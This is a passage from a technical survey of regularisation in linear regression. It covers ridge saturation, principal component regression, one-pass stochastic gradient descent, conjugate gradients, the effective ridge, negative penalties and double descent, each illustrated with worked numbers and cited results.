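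In this setting, ridge can saturate at lower smoothness. For example, when n = d^1.5 and r = 0.75, the best possible rate is d^(−1.5). Ridge with penalty λ leaves a squared bias of order λ² in the constant function. It also keeps a fraction of about 1/(dλ) of the noise in each of the d linear directions, which adds a variance of order 1/(ndλ²). The penalty that best balances the two is λ = d^(−0.625), which gives an excess risk of order d^(−1.25). Flow stopped at t = d^0.5 leaves only e^(−√d) of the constant function and attains d^(−1.5). Iterated ridge with two passes also attains this rate. Ridge does worse because of the sharp drop between blocks, which means that no single penalty both fits the constant accurately and suppresses the linear directions.

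For rougher targets, the choice of method may not affect the rate. With n = d^1.5 and r = 0.25, ridge and flow both attain the best rate, d^(−0.5), even when the regularisation is reduced until they fit the data exactly. With r = 0.75, an exact fit also gives d^(−0.5), which is far worse than the best rate for that target. These rates describe only how the error scales with d, so reducing the regularisation can still change the error by a constant factor.

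### Principal component regression

A hard cutoff avoids saturation because it leaves no bias in the directions it keeps. Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011), in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, proved that principal component regression, which uses a hard cutoff, has at most four times the risk of ridge when the inputs are fixed.

The factor of four comes from comparing the errors in each direction when the cutoff equals λ. If s > λ, the cutoff filter has no bias and keeps all the variance, while ridge keeps more than half of the estimate and so has more than a quarter of that variance. If s ≤ λ, the cutoff filter has no variance but loses all the signal, while ridge loses at least half of the signal and so has at least a quarter of that squared bias. In both cases, the cutoff filter's error is at most four times ridge's.

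This argument uses only the fact that ridge's shrinkage factor increases with s and equals one half at s = λ. The same factor of four therefore holds for gradient flow with the cutoff at (log 2)/t, and for any other monotone filter with the cutoff at the eigenvalue where it keeps half of the estimate.

With random inputs, the argument again fails because excess risk has cross terms. A small change in one sample eigenvalue can also push it across a hard cutoff, which adds a whole direction to the fit or removes one. Wu and colleagues left principal component regression out of their comparison because they knew of no sharp bound for it with random inputs.

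### One pass of stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent updates the coefficients using one example at a time. The version that Wu and colleagues study uses each example once and halves the step size about log n times. Neither this version nor ordinary gradient descent dominates the other.

A single pass over the data is too short when the target is rough enough that r < (a − 1)/(2a). Its step sizes sum to at most order n, and the best stopping time, n^(a/(1+2ar)), is then of larger order. With a = 2 and r = 0.1, gradient descent needs a time of n^1.43 to attain its rate of n^(−0.286), while one pass attains only n^(−0.2), up to logarithmic factors.

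One pass of stochastic gradient descent can even beat gradient descent at every stopping time. Wu and colleagues construct a problem with p ≥ n² features. The first feature has variance n^(−0.9) and contains all the signal, which has variance 1. Each of the others has variance 1/p and no signal. Gradient descent has an excess risk of at least order n^(−0.2), however long it runs, while one pass of stochastic gradient descent attains order (log n)/n. The result holds even if the labels contain no noise.

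The useless features cause the damage because there are so many that each training input has a component of length about 1 that is nearly perpendicular to all the other inputs. Gradient descent can fit each label partly through this component, so the training error disappears and learning stops before the first feature reaches its full coefficient. The exact fit recovers a fraction n^0.1/(1 + n^0.1) of that coefficient, as if there were a ridge penalty of 1/n that cannot be removed. Stopping sooner recovers less. In a single pass, by contrast, every example is new, so memorising earlier examples does not hide the remaining error.

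With the step sizes in the theorem and p = n², a single pass overtakes gradient descent only at about 10³⁰ examples. With a million examples, gradient descent run to convergence has an excess risk of about 0.04, while a single pass has an excess risk of at least 0.75 because its expected coefficient is still far from the truth. The construction proves that no general dominance theorem is possible, but it gives no reason to prefer a single pass at realistic sample sizes.

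Wu and colleagues also give a condition that rules out such examples. The condition is that, for every level μ, the eigenvalues below μ add up to at most a constant times μ times the number of eigenvalues above μ. When it holds, along with the earlier assumptions on the inputs, noise and signal-to-noise ratio, gradient descent is never worse than one pass by more than a constant factor. Eigenvalues that decay exponentially or as i^(−a) with a > 1 satisfy the condition. The spiked example violates it because its small eigenvalues add up to nearly 1.

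Both methods are special cases of making several passes through the data in order. Stopping after the first pass gives the one-pass method, and making the steps very small gives gradient flow. Whether several passes can beat the better of the two is an open question.

### Conjugate gradients

The conjugate gradient method is a standard fast solver for large least-squares problems, and statisticians know it as partial least squares. Like gradient descent, it leaves a residual filter that is a polynomial in s after k steps. Gradient descent always uses the polynomial (1 − ηs)^k. Conjugate gradients instead use whichever polynomial P of degree k, with P(0) = 1, gives the smallest training error,

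∑ P(s_i)² (u_iᵀy)².

The filter therefore depends on the labels. For the two thermometers, suppose the least-squares fit is (1, 0). The first step of conjugate gradients gives about (0.505, 0.495), which fits the sum of the coefficients almost perfectly but only 1% of their difference. If the least-squares fit is instead (1, −1), the labels have no component along the strong direction, and the first step reaches (1, −1) exactly. In both cases, gradient flow needs a time of about 50 to fit most of the difference. Conjugate gradients can fit a weak direction early if the labels vary strongly along it, whether that variation is signal or noise.

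Because of this dependence, the filter is correlated with the noise, so the product of the two error terms no longer averages to zero and the usual split into bias and variance fails. The polynomial can also fall outside 0 to 1 at large eigenvalues. *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression* (Hucker, Reiß and Stark, 2025) avoids both problems by using only eigenvalues below the polynomial's first zero. There the polynomial is at most e^(−ρs), where ρ is the absolute value of its slope at s = 0, so ρ acts as a data-dependent stopping time.

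They prove that the lowest in-sample error along the conjugate gradient path is at most 25.9(1 + C) times the lowest error of gradient flow over times of at least 1/(2s₁). Multiplying by Ali and colleagues' constant gives a bound of 43.7(1 + C) times the lowest error of ridge over penalties up to 2s₁. C depends only on the sample eigenvalues. It stays bounded if they decay like i^(−α) with α > 1, but grows with p if α < 1.

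These constants are far too large to predict performance, and the paths were much closer in practice. In a simulation with 400 examples and 500 features, Hucker and colleagues found that the lowest error of conjugate gradients was slightly above those of gradient descent and ridge. On data relating a bacterium's gene expression to its riboflavin production, the three minima were again similar, and conjugate gradients had the lowest. In both cases, conjugate gradients reached their minimum in far fewer steps than gradient descent.

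Hucker and colleagues do not expect a bound in the opposite direction. Earlier work found that when a few hidden factors drive both the features and the labels, conjugate gradients can have a small error where methods that choose their filter from the features alone may not.

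## From the sample spectrum to the population spectrum

The excess-risk formula for spectral filters uses eigenvalues s_i and eigenvectors v_i computed from the training set. A prediction made before drawing the sample can use only the population covariance C, whose eigenvalues are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … (the subscripts distinguish them from the penalty λ). Replacing each s_i with λ_i works when n is much larger than p. Otherwise the two sets of eigenvalues differ systematically, and the substitution can be badly wrong. For ridge regression, the remedy is to also replace λ with a larger penalty κ, called the effective ridge.

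### How sampling distorts the spectrum

Suppose the features are independent with unit variance, so that every population eigenvalue is 1. For large n and p, the non-zero sample eigenvalues fill the interval from (1 − √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))², by the Marchenko–Pastur law. With 1,000 examples and 10 features, the interval is 0.81 to 1.21. With 250 features, it is 0.25 to 2.25. With 4,000 features, 1,000 eigenvalues lie between 1 and 9, and the other 3,000 are zero.

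The eigenvalues still average 1 in each case, but the largest are too large and the smallest too small. The first sample eigenvector is the direction with the most variance in this sample, so it picks up chance variation as well as real variation. Collecting more examples does not help if p grows in proportion. The sample eigenvectors are unreliable for the same reason, and each population direction overlaps many of them.

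### Leaving one example out

An argument that removes one training example shows how κ arises. Let β̂₋ⱼ be the ridge fit without example j, keeping nλ the same. Putting the example back pulls the fit towards y_j, and a standard matrix identity gives the exact effect on the residual:

y_j − x_jᵀβ̂ = (y_j − x_jᵀβ̂₋ⱼ) / (1 + h_j), where h_j = x_jᵀ(X₋ⱼᵀX₋ⱼ + nλI)⁻¹x_j

and X₋ⱼ is X without row j. The input x_j is independent of the other examples, and h_j adds up contributions from many directions. It is therefore nearly the same for every example, so we can write h for all of them.

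The ridge solution satisfies nλβ̂ = Xᵀ(y − Xβ̂), and the right-hand side is the sum of each input times its residual. Substituting the identity gives

β̂ = (1/(nκ)) ∑ x_j (y_j − x_jᵀβ̂₋ⱼ), with κ = λ(1 + h).

Now average over training sets. Since x_j is independent of β̂₋ⱼ, each term in the sum averages C(β₀ − β̄), where β̄ is the average fit, which one example barely changes. Hence κβ̄ = C(β₀ − β̄), and along a population eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_i the average fit keeps a fraction

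λ_i / (λ_i + κ)

of the signal. On average, ridge on a random sample with penalty λ behaves like ridge on the population with penalty κ.

It remains to find h. Without noise, β̂ = β₀ − nλ(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹β₀. Comparing this with β̄ shows that (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹ averages (κ/(nλ))(C + κI)⁻¹. The expected value of h is the trace of C times this matrix, so κ = λ + λh becomes

κ = λ + (κ/n) ∑ λ_i/(λ_i + κ).

The sum is the degrees of freedom, df₁(κ). It counts each direction with a weight near 1 if λ_i is much larger than κ and near 0 if λ_i is much smaller. Rearranging gives κ = λ/(1 − df₁(κ)/n), so κ is close to λ when the fit uses few directions relative to n. In the two-thermometer example with 100 readings and λ = 0.02, κ is 0.0203. In the earlier calculation of ridge's rate on smooth targets, which used a million examples, κ exceeded λ by about 0.002%, so treating sample eigenvalues as population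 eigenvalues did not materially affect the result.

### The risk in terms of κ

The fit also varies around its average. In the sum for β̂, the error on a left-out example has variance σ² + R, where R is the excess risk. Signal that the model fails to predict therefore acts as extra label noise. Population ridge with penalty κ and this larger noise has excess risk

R = κ² ∑ λ_iθ_i²/(λ_i + κ)² + (σ² + R) df₂(κ)/n,

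where θ_i now denotes the signal along the i-th population eigenvector and df₂(κ) = ∑ λ_i²/(λ_i + κ)². Solving for R and separating the noise from the signal gives

variance = σ² df₂ / (n − df₂),

squared bias = κ² β₀ᵀC(C + κI)⁻²β₀ / (1 − df₂/n).

Both formulas depend on the penalty only through κ. For ordinary least squares with p < n, κ = 0 and df₂ = p, so the variance is σ²p/(n − p) regardless of the eigenvalues. The in-sample error is σ²p/n. As p approaches n, the variance grows without bound, while the in-sample error approaches σ².

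### Weak directions as a hidden penalty

When λ = 0, the equation for κ has the solution κ = 0 and possibly a positive solution, where df₁(κ) = n. As κ rises from zero, df₁ falls steadily from p towards zero, so the positive solution exists exactly when p > n. It is the limit of κ as λ shrinks to zero. The minimum-norm interpolator therefore behaves like ridge with a positive penalty, even though λ = 0.

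The penalty comes from directions too weak to fit. If λ_i is much smaller than κ for every i > k, then (κ/n)·λ_i/(λ_i + κ) is close to λ_i/n. Together these directions add about

(1/n) ∑_{i>k} λ_i

to the penalty on the k stronger ones. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, proved bounds of this form: up to constant factors, the risk is the in-sample formula with population eigenvalues and this sum added to λ.

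The same mechanism limited gradient descent in the earlier example with at least n² features. The weak parts of different training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so they add about ∑_{i>k} λ_i to every diagonal entry of the kernel matrix XXᵀ and little to the other entries, just as a ridge penalty adds nλ to the diagonal.

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, turned this into an exact limit. They append q columns of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance nλ/q to X, and compute the minimum-norm fit. As q grows, the coefficients on the original features converge to the ridge solution with penalty λ. The predictions also converge to the ridge predictions, even if new inputs carry their own random entries. In a simulation with 64 examples and 50 real features, the fit was very close to the limit with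 about 200 random columns.

### Which data the formulas cover

The early proofs assumed that n and p grow together with p/n tending to a constant. Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, object that a real data set has a single n and p. With 1,000 examples and 50 features, it is unclear whether to treat p as fixed, proportional to n, or something in between. In the proportional setting, the data distribution also changes as the sample grows, so the setting does not describe a fixed kernel.

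Another weakness was additive error. Hastie and colleagues had bounded the error of the variance formula for interpolation by a constant times n^(−1/7), which is still 0.14 times the constant at a million examples. If the true excess risk is 0.01, such a bound is almost useless for estimating it.

Cheng and Montanari prove that the formulas hold up to a factor close to 1, for any p, including infinity. Their assumptions are:

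- The total variance of the inputs is finite, and the tail of the spectrum is not too heavy: for each k up to n, the eigenvalues from the k-th onwards add up to at most a limited multiple of the k-th. The multiple may depend on n, and the approximation is better when it is smaller.
- After rescaling to unit variance, the input components are independent with tails no heavier than Gaussian, or they satisfy a concentration condition that allows some dependence.
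- The sum ∑ θ_i²/λ_i is finite, which is the source condition with r = 1.

The condition on the inputs is restrictive. It makes quantities like h_j nearly equal across examples, which need not hold for features computed from a few raw inputs, such as those of a kernel in fixed dimension.

### Gradient flow and other smooth filters

Cheng extends these results from ridge to any filter that is analytic around the sample spectrum, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near each point there. This includes gradient flow and iterated ridge but excludes principal component regression, because its hard cutoff is discontinuous.

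A single κ is no longer enough. For each population direction j, Cheng defines a probability distribution μ_j over sample eigenvalues. It predicts what share of the direction's squared length lies along sample eigenvectors with each eigenvalue s, including s = 0. The equation for κ, extended to complex penalties, determines every μ_j from C and n alone. For gradient flow, let L_j(t) be the average of e^(−ts) under μ_j. This is the fraction of the signal in direction j that remains unfitted at time t, averaged over training sets. The variance is

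(σ²/n) ∑_j λ_j ∫₀ᵗ [L_j(r) − L_j(r + t)] dr,

and the squared bias is

∑_j λ_jθ_j² [L_j(t)² + D_j(t)].

The term L_j(t)² is the squared error of the average noiseless fit. D_j(t), which is never negative, accounts for how much the noiseless fit varies between samples of inputs. The ridge formula accounts for this variation by dividing by 1 − df₂/n.

Each μ_j has mean λ_j but is spread out. If every μ_j were concentrated at λ_j, then L_j(t) would be e^(−tλ_j) and D_j would vanish, so population eigenvalues could simply replace sample eigenvalues. Because e^(−ts) is convex in s, its average over the spread is larger than its value at the mean, so flow on a sample fits each population direction more slowly than this substitution would give. With 1,000 examples and 4,000 independent unit-variance features, three-quarters of the mass of each μ_j lies at s = 0, so L_j falls from 1 and levels off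 at 0.75, whereas under the substitution it would fall to zero.

Cheng gives error rates for two infinite spectra, one decaying as i^(−1−α) and the other slightly faster than 1/i. The error in the variance is of order σ²/n. The error in the squared bias is of order

(η + 1/t)² ∑ θ_i²/λ_i / √n,

where η is the scale of the smallest sample eigenvalues. The bias converges more slowly because it depends on the particular directions that contain the signal, while the variance averages over all of them. Both rates omit dozens of powers of log n, so the bounds guarantee little at ordinary sample sizes.

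In simulations with Gaussian inputs and 64 to 512 examples, the predicted risk of gradient flow closely matched the average over 400 training sets. For eigenvalues i^(−1.05), training to convergence was best at every sample size tried, even though the labels were slightly noisy. This is consistent with the theorem that some finite stopping time always helps, because the theorem averages over targets with equal signal in every direction, while Cheng's targets were fixed and had their signal concentrated in a limited range of directions.

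### Why the best penalty can be zero or negative

When p > n, κ is already positive at a penalty of λ = 0, and raising λ raises it further. If the risk is lowest at a κ smaller than the one at λ = 0, no positive penalty can reach that minimum. Zero is then better than any positive penalty, and a negative one may be better still.

With a negative penalty, the objective has no minimum, because the coefficients can grow without limit along directions that the training inputs do not cover. The formula β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y still makes sense as long as |λ| is below the smallest non-zero sample eigenvalue. Its shrinkage factor, s/(s − |λ|), is then greater than 1. This can help because an exact fit to the training labels still places part of the strong signal in weak directions, where that part contributes little to predictions on new inputs.

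Kobak and colleagues simulated this with 64 examples and p equally correlated Gaussian features. For p = 1,000, the covariance has one eigenvalue of 101 and 999 eigenvalues of 1. The signal lies entirely in the strong direction and has variance 10, while the noise has variance 1. The κ formulas give these predictions.

| Penalty λ | κ | Signal kept | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
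| −5 | 9.2 | 92% | 0.083 | 0.194 | 0.278 |
| −2.35 | 12.3 | 89% | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.243 |
| 0 | 14.8 | 87% | 0.177 | 0.080 | 0.257 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 83% | 0.290 | 0.048 | 0.338 |

The predicted optimal penalty is −2.35. The best penalty in the simulation was −150 for an objective without the factor 1/n, which is equivalent to −2.34 with that factor. The gain over the minimum-norm fit is only about 5%. In the same family of simulations, the best penalty became negative once p exceeded roughly 600.

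### Real data

Kobak and colleagues first used ridge regression to predict ten clinical chemistry values from the expression of 3,116 genes in the livers of 64 rats, and estimated the error by cross-validation. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the error had a clear minimum at a positive penalty. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried was best for five of the ten values. For four others, a larger penalty was best, but the error at penalties near zero was close to the minimum. The experiment did not include negative penalties, so it supports only the claim that a zero penalty can be nearly optimal.

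They tested negative penalties on MNIST, using 64 handwritten digits, 2,000 random Fourier features and the digit's value as the label. The best penalty was about −80, or −1.25 with the factor 1/n. This figure comes from averaging over only 80 of the 100 training sets, because in the other 20 the smallest non-zero eigenvalue was so low that the error blew up at some of the negative penalties. Using negative ridge therefore requires checking that eigenvalue for each sample.

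*Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) repeated the MNIST experiment with centred data and compared negative ridge with a simpler correction, multiplying the minimum-norm fit by a constant above 1. Both beat the minimum-norm fit, and the constant did slightly better than the best negative penalty (p = 0.03). Much of the benefit of a negative penalty may therefore come from undoing a roughly uniform shrinkage, though the constant did not always do better on two further data sets with few samples.

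### Conditions on the signal and the noise

Wu and Xu found when the best penalty is negative, in the limit where n and p grow in proportion and the population eigenvalues stay between two positive constants. The answer depends on how the average squared signal in a direction varies with its eigenvalue. When p > n and there is little noise:

- If the signal is stronger in directions with larger eigenvalues, the best penalty is negative. Any positive penalty increases the bias.
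- If the signal is weaker in those directions, the best penalty is positive, even without label noise. The sample cannot determine the strong signal in the weak directions, so that signal acts as noise when the model fits the rest.

If signal strength is unrelated to the eigenvalue, the earlier formula σ²/(nτ²) gives the best penalty, which is never negative. Earlier theory covered only randomly oriented targets or equal eigenvalues, so it missed the negative case. Raising λ always reduces the variance, so with enough noise the best penalty becomes positive for any target. When p < n, the best penalty is never negative, because κ is zero at λ = 0 and there is no hidden penalty for a negative λ to cancel.

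Tsigler and Bartlett give sufficient conditions that do not require proportional growth. They assume that the inputs have independent components and that the target's coefficients have random signs. The spectrum must drop sharply from k strong directions to a weak tail. The penalty that the tail creates, (1/n)∑_{i>k} λ_i, must be much larger than any eigenvalue in the tail, so that it acts almost uniformly. The tail must contain little signal compared with the bias that its penalty causes, and the label noise must be small.

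Under these conditions, a negative penalty can reduce the excess risk by an arbitrarily large factor. To reduce it by more than a constant factor, λ must cancel nearly all of the tail's contribution, because cancelling half of it reduces κ by only about half. Tsigler and Bartlett do not know whether their conditions are also necessary.

### Cancelling more than negative ridge can

Negative ridge often cannot cancel the whole hidden penalty, because |λ| must stay below the smallest non-zero sample eigenvalue. In the simulation with 1,000 features, the weak directions contribute c = 999/64 ≈ 15.6 to κ, but the smallest non-zero sample eigenvalue is about 8.7. As λ falls towards −8.7, κ falls only to about 3, while df₂ approaches n and the variance grows without limit. Negative ridge also amplifies the wrong directions most, because s/(s − |λ|) is largest for the smallest sample eigenvalues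 s.

Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints*, avoids both problems by stopping early. The method runs gradient flow from zero on the training error minus a squared-length term,

(1/2n)‖y − Xb‖² − (ν/2)‖b‖²,

and stops at time t. Its shrinkage factor is

g(s) = [s/(s − ν)] (1 − e^(−(s−ν)t)).

At s = ν the factor has the finite value νt, so ν can exceed the smallest eigenvalue. Without early stopping, the coefficients would grow without limit in directions with s < ν. Zhao proves that the factor exceeds 1 only above some eigenvalue, so the method can amplify strong directions while shrinking weak ones. Zhao calls this mixed-sign regularisation.

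Suppose all the strong directions have population eigenvalue ℓ. Their sample eigenvalues are then about ℓ + c, and the minimum-norm fit keeps about ℓ/(ℓ + c) of the signal in these directions. Setting ν = ℓ + c and t = 1/ℓ gives g = (ℓ + c)/ℓ in these directions, which cancels the loss exactly. With ℓ = 101 and c = 15.6, g is 1.15 in the strong directions and about 0.27 where s = c.

Zhao compares the methods on a family of problems with Gaussian inputs. The inputs have a fixed number of equally strong directions, which contain all the signal, and about n^(1+ζ) weak directions of variance n^(−ζ), for some ζ between 0 and 1. The excess risk of the new method is at most of order n^(−ζ), while that of the best allowable negative ridge is at least of order n^(−ζ/2). For positive ridge and ordinary gradient flow, the excess risk does not tend to zero.

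This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because multiplying the minimum-norm fit by (ℓ + c)/ℓ would make the same correction. One ordinary gradient step of size 1/ℓ, which is large enough to overshoot, would also make it. That is consistent with Wu and colleagues' conjecture that gradient descent with large steps can have the effect of a negative penalty.

A second theorem covers strong directions with different eigenvalues. These directions lose different fractions of their signal, so no single constant can correct them all. With ν = c, the factor in each strong direction approaches the right correction, (λ_i + c)/λ_i, as t grows. Under further conditions on the spectrum, Zhao proves that this choice has risk of a lower order than negative ridge, positive ridge, ordinary gradient flow and any rescaling of the minimum-norm fit. The theorem still requires Gaussian inputs and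 a target with no signal in the weak directions, which is the case where cancelling the hidden penalty helps most.

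## Double descent

As a model gains parameters, its test error often falls, rises to a peak where the model can just fit every training label, and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent. In linear models the peak comes from dividing label noise by eigenvalues close to zero, and a suitable penalty or stopping time removes the peak.

### The observation

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). In one experiment, they represented each of 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST by N random Fourier features, which are waves of random direction and frequency across the pixel values. The model learns only one weight per wave, by minimum-norm least squares, so it is linear in its parameters.

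For small N, the test error followed the textbook U-shape. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the model first fitted every label and could not classify new digits. With more features the error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U. The limit of infinitely many features, which is minimum-norm interpolation with a Gaussian kernel, had a lower test error than any finite N. The norm of the coefficients also peaked at N = 10,000.

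Neural networks with one hidden layer gave a similar curve. A classifier with ten outputs has to match ten numbers per example, so with 4,000 images of digits the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. By the same count, a network would need a billion parameters to reach the threshold on a data set with a million images and a thousand classes.

Others had seen such peaks before. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, trace the effect back to work by Opper in 1995. Belkin and colleagues suggest that most researchers overlooked the peak because it is narrow and because they nearly always used regularisation, which flattens it.

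### Why the peak is at p = n

Suppose the features are independent with unit variance. The variance of an unfiltered fit is then (σ²/n) ∑ 1/s_i, summed over the non-zero sample eigenvalues s_i. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the smallest of these is close to (1 − √γ)², where γ = p/n. This value is 0.17 at γ = 2, 0.0024 at γ = 1.1 and zero at γ = 1. Very small non-zero eigenvalues therefore occur only near the threshold γ = 1, where least squares fits some directions that vary far too little in the sample to determine their coefficients accurately.

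When p < n, the sum comes to the σ²p/(n − p) that the effective-ridge formulas gave earlier, or

variance = σ²γ/(1 − γ).

When p > n, the variance is σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The j-th diagonal entry of this inverse is one over the squared length of the part of input x_j that the other n − 1 inputs cannot reproduce. That part lies in p − n + 1 dimensions, and each dimension adds about 1 to its squared length. The n entries therefore add up to about n/(p − n + 1), and for large n and p

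variance = σ²/(γ − 1).

As p falls towards n, the component of each input orthogonal to the other inputs becomes very small, so the fit must use very large coefficients to match the noise in that input's label.

### The curve for independent features

Below the threshold the fit has no bias. Above it, the fit misses a fraction 1 − n/p of the squared signal r² = ‖β₀‖², as the earlier symmetry argument showed. The excess risk is therefore

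σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Hastie and colleagues prove that the risk converges to this curve as n and p grow in proportion, even if the features are not Gaussian. The table uses σ² = 1 and r² = 5.

| γ = p/n | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 |
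| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.24 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

Predicting zero everywhere has an excess risk of r² = 5. Least squares has a higher risk than this between γ = 0.83 and γ = 1.25. Past the threshold, the risk falls to 3.47 at γ = 1.81, then climbs slowly back towards 5 as the fit loses more of the signal. If r² is no larger than σ², the second descent never falls below the risk of predicting zero.

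The best model in this example is underparameterised, and the error in the second descent stays well above that model's error. This is because every model in the table contains the whole target, however small p is, so a larger p only spreads the same signal over more coefficients. In practice, people add features because the smaller model leaves out part of the target.

### When the largest model is best

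Hastie and colleagues also study a misspecified model, in which the labels depend on features that the model does not include. If the features are independent, the missing part of the signal, with variance M, behaves exactly like extra label noise. In the formulas above, σ² becomes σ² + M and r² becomes r² − M, and the error on new inputs gains a further M that no fit can remove. The variance of the fit then diverges at γ = 1 even if the labels contain no noise.

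Adding features reduces M. With M = r²(1 + γ)^(−1.5) and the same σ² and r² as before, the lowest error is 4.93 below the threshold, at γ = 0.1, and 4.33 above it, at γ = 3.5. The best unpenalised model is now overparameterised, though neither of these models is much better than predicting zero.

The gain is far larger when the signal lies in strong directions. In a second model from the same paper, 20 hidden factors determine the label, and each feature is a noisy measurement of a combination of these factors. All the signal then lies in 20 strong directions of the p features, each with variance 1 + p/20. With 400 examples and no label noise, the effective-ridge formulas give the following errors, where predicting zero would have an error of 1.

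| Features p | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|
| 190 (best below the threshold) | 0.18 |
| 440 | 0.48 |
| 800 | 0.051 |
| 4,000 | 0.008 |

The error keeps falling however many features are added past the threshold. Each new feature is another measurement of the same 20 factors, so the measurement noise averages out. The sample also determines the strong directions well, so the fit loses little signal even when p is ten times n. Hastie and colleagues find that the best ridge penalty tends to zero with this many features.

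The better side of the peak can also depend on the noise. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2026) analyses regression on n random rows and p random columns of a discrete Fourier matrix. The risk is infinite at p = n. According to the paper's formulas, the risk is lowest on the overparameterised side when the total noise energy is below the total signal energy. When the noise is stronger, the risk is lowest with almost no features.

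The second descent also depends on the minimum-norm rule suiting the target. *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) describes an experiment on 3,000 MNIST digits in which the fit favoured coefficients close to a random point instead of the origin. As the point moved away from the origin, performance worsened and the benefit of extra features disappeared. In the isotropic formula, moving the point a distance R in a random direction replaces r² with r² + R² on average. With R² = 5, the lowest risk past the threshold rises from 3.47 to 5.32, which is worse than predicting zero.

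### Contaminated training data

In *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, Werner (2026) compared the minimum-norm interpolator, which fits every label, with robust methods such as regression with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large residuals. The simulations used 50 training examples and clean test data. In some runs Werner added 100 to between 10% and 50% of the labels, and in others corrupted entries of the inputs. With enough features, the interpolator had lower test error than the robust methods.

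The variance argument explains why more features help. With independent Gaussian features, a fixed error vector e in the labels adds about ‖e‖²/(p − n) to the risk. Five labels that are each wrong by 100 add about 5,000 with 60 features but only 17 with 3,000 features. The Huber loss offers less protection in large models because, as Werner observed, minimizing it also fits the training data exactly when p is large enough.

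The interpolator can beat the robust methods without having learned the target. In the runs with independent features and Gaussian coefficients, 20 features matter and the signal has a variance of about 20. At 3,000 features the formula gives a squared bias of 19.7, so the fit has lost nearly all the signal. Adding the 17 from contamination makes its error higher than that of predicting zero. Werner also simulated correlated features with one strong direction, where a large model has a better chance of keeping real signal.

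### Tuning removes the peak

Ridge regression and early stopping both limit the noise that a direction with a small eigenvalue can contribute. Under ridge, a direction with eigenvalue s has variance (σ²/n) s/(s + λ)², which is at most σ²/(4nλ). Under gradient flow stopped at time t, its variance is at most about 0.41 tσ²/n. Neither bound depends on s, so the variance does not diverge as s approaches zero.

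With σ² = 1 and r² = 5, the best ridge penalty at γ = 1 is λ* = 0.2. The squared bias is then 1.09 and the variance 0.70, so the excess risk is 1.79, whereas the unpenalised fit has infinite risk. Tuned ridge has a risk of 1.59 at γ = 0.9 and 1.98 at γ = 1.1, so the peak at γ = 1 is gone. At γ = 5, where the smallest nonzero eigenvalues are far from zero, tuning lowers the risk only from 4.25 to 4.19.

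Gradient flow stopped at t = 3 does almost as well at the peak, with an excess risk of 1.84. If training continues, the variance at γ = 1 grows roughly as 0.66σ²√t, reaching about 6 at t = 100 and 66 at t = 10,000, so a tall peak takes a long time to form. Belkin and colleagues note that practitioners usually stop training a network when its estimated test error no longer improves, which makes the peak hard to see.

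Tuning can also change which model size looks best. In the misspecified example, tuned ridge has its lowest error, about 3.68, at a γ slightly above 1. Hastie and colleagues point out that this reverses the advice for minimum-norm fits, which is to choose a γ well away from the threshold.

The peak also means that more data can make a fit worse. With 500 features, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, going from 250 examples to 450 moves γ from 2 to 1.11 and raises the excess risk of the minimum-norm fit from 0.75 to 2.35. The excess risk of tuned ridge falls from 0.64 to 0.43.

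Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that this improvement is guaranteed for independent Gaussian features of equal variance. Their result holds for every fixed target and every n and p, with no need for a large-sample limit. With the best penalty, the expected excess risk is the average over training sets of

∑ σ²/(n s_i + pσ²/r²),

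summed over all p directions. Adding an example to X can only raise the values n s_i or leave them unchanged, so every term falls or stays the same. A penalty larger than the best one also gives a risk that never rises with more data.

"Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent" proves a similar result for model size. The inputs have many independent features, and the model is fit only to a random projection of them onto d dimensions. With the best ridge penalty for each d, a larger d never increases the expected risk.

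These theorems assume equal feature variances, but Nakkiran and colleagues found the same behaviour in more general experiments. In one, 15 features had variance 10 and another 15 had variance 1. The risk of the unpenalised fit peaked twice, at 15 and at 30 examples, as the sample became just large enough to determine each group. With a tuned ridge penalty, the risk had no peaks. They also trained five-layer convolutional networks of varying width on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Without weight decay, which is a ridge penalty on the weights, the test error showed double descent. With the best weight decay for each width, the error fell almost steadily as width increased.

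The expected test error of tuned ridge does not always fall as training examples are added. Their counterexample has two features, only one of which is non-zero in any example. In 98% of examples the first feature is 1 and the label is 1. In the other 2% the second feature is 1 and the label is +20 or −20 at random. The expected test error of the best ridge fit is below 8.157 with one training example and above 8.179 with two. A sample that contains both kinds of example needs a light penalty on one feature and a heavy one on the other, but ridge applies the same penalty to both. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the noise does not depend on the input.

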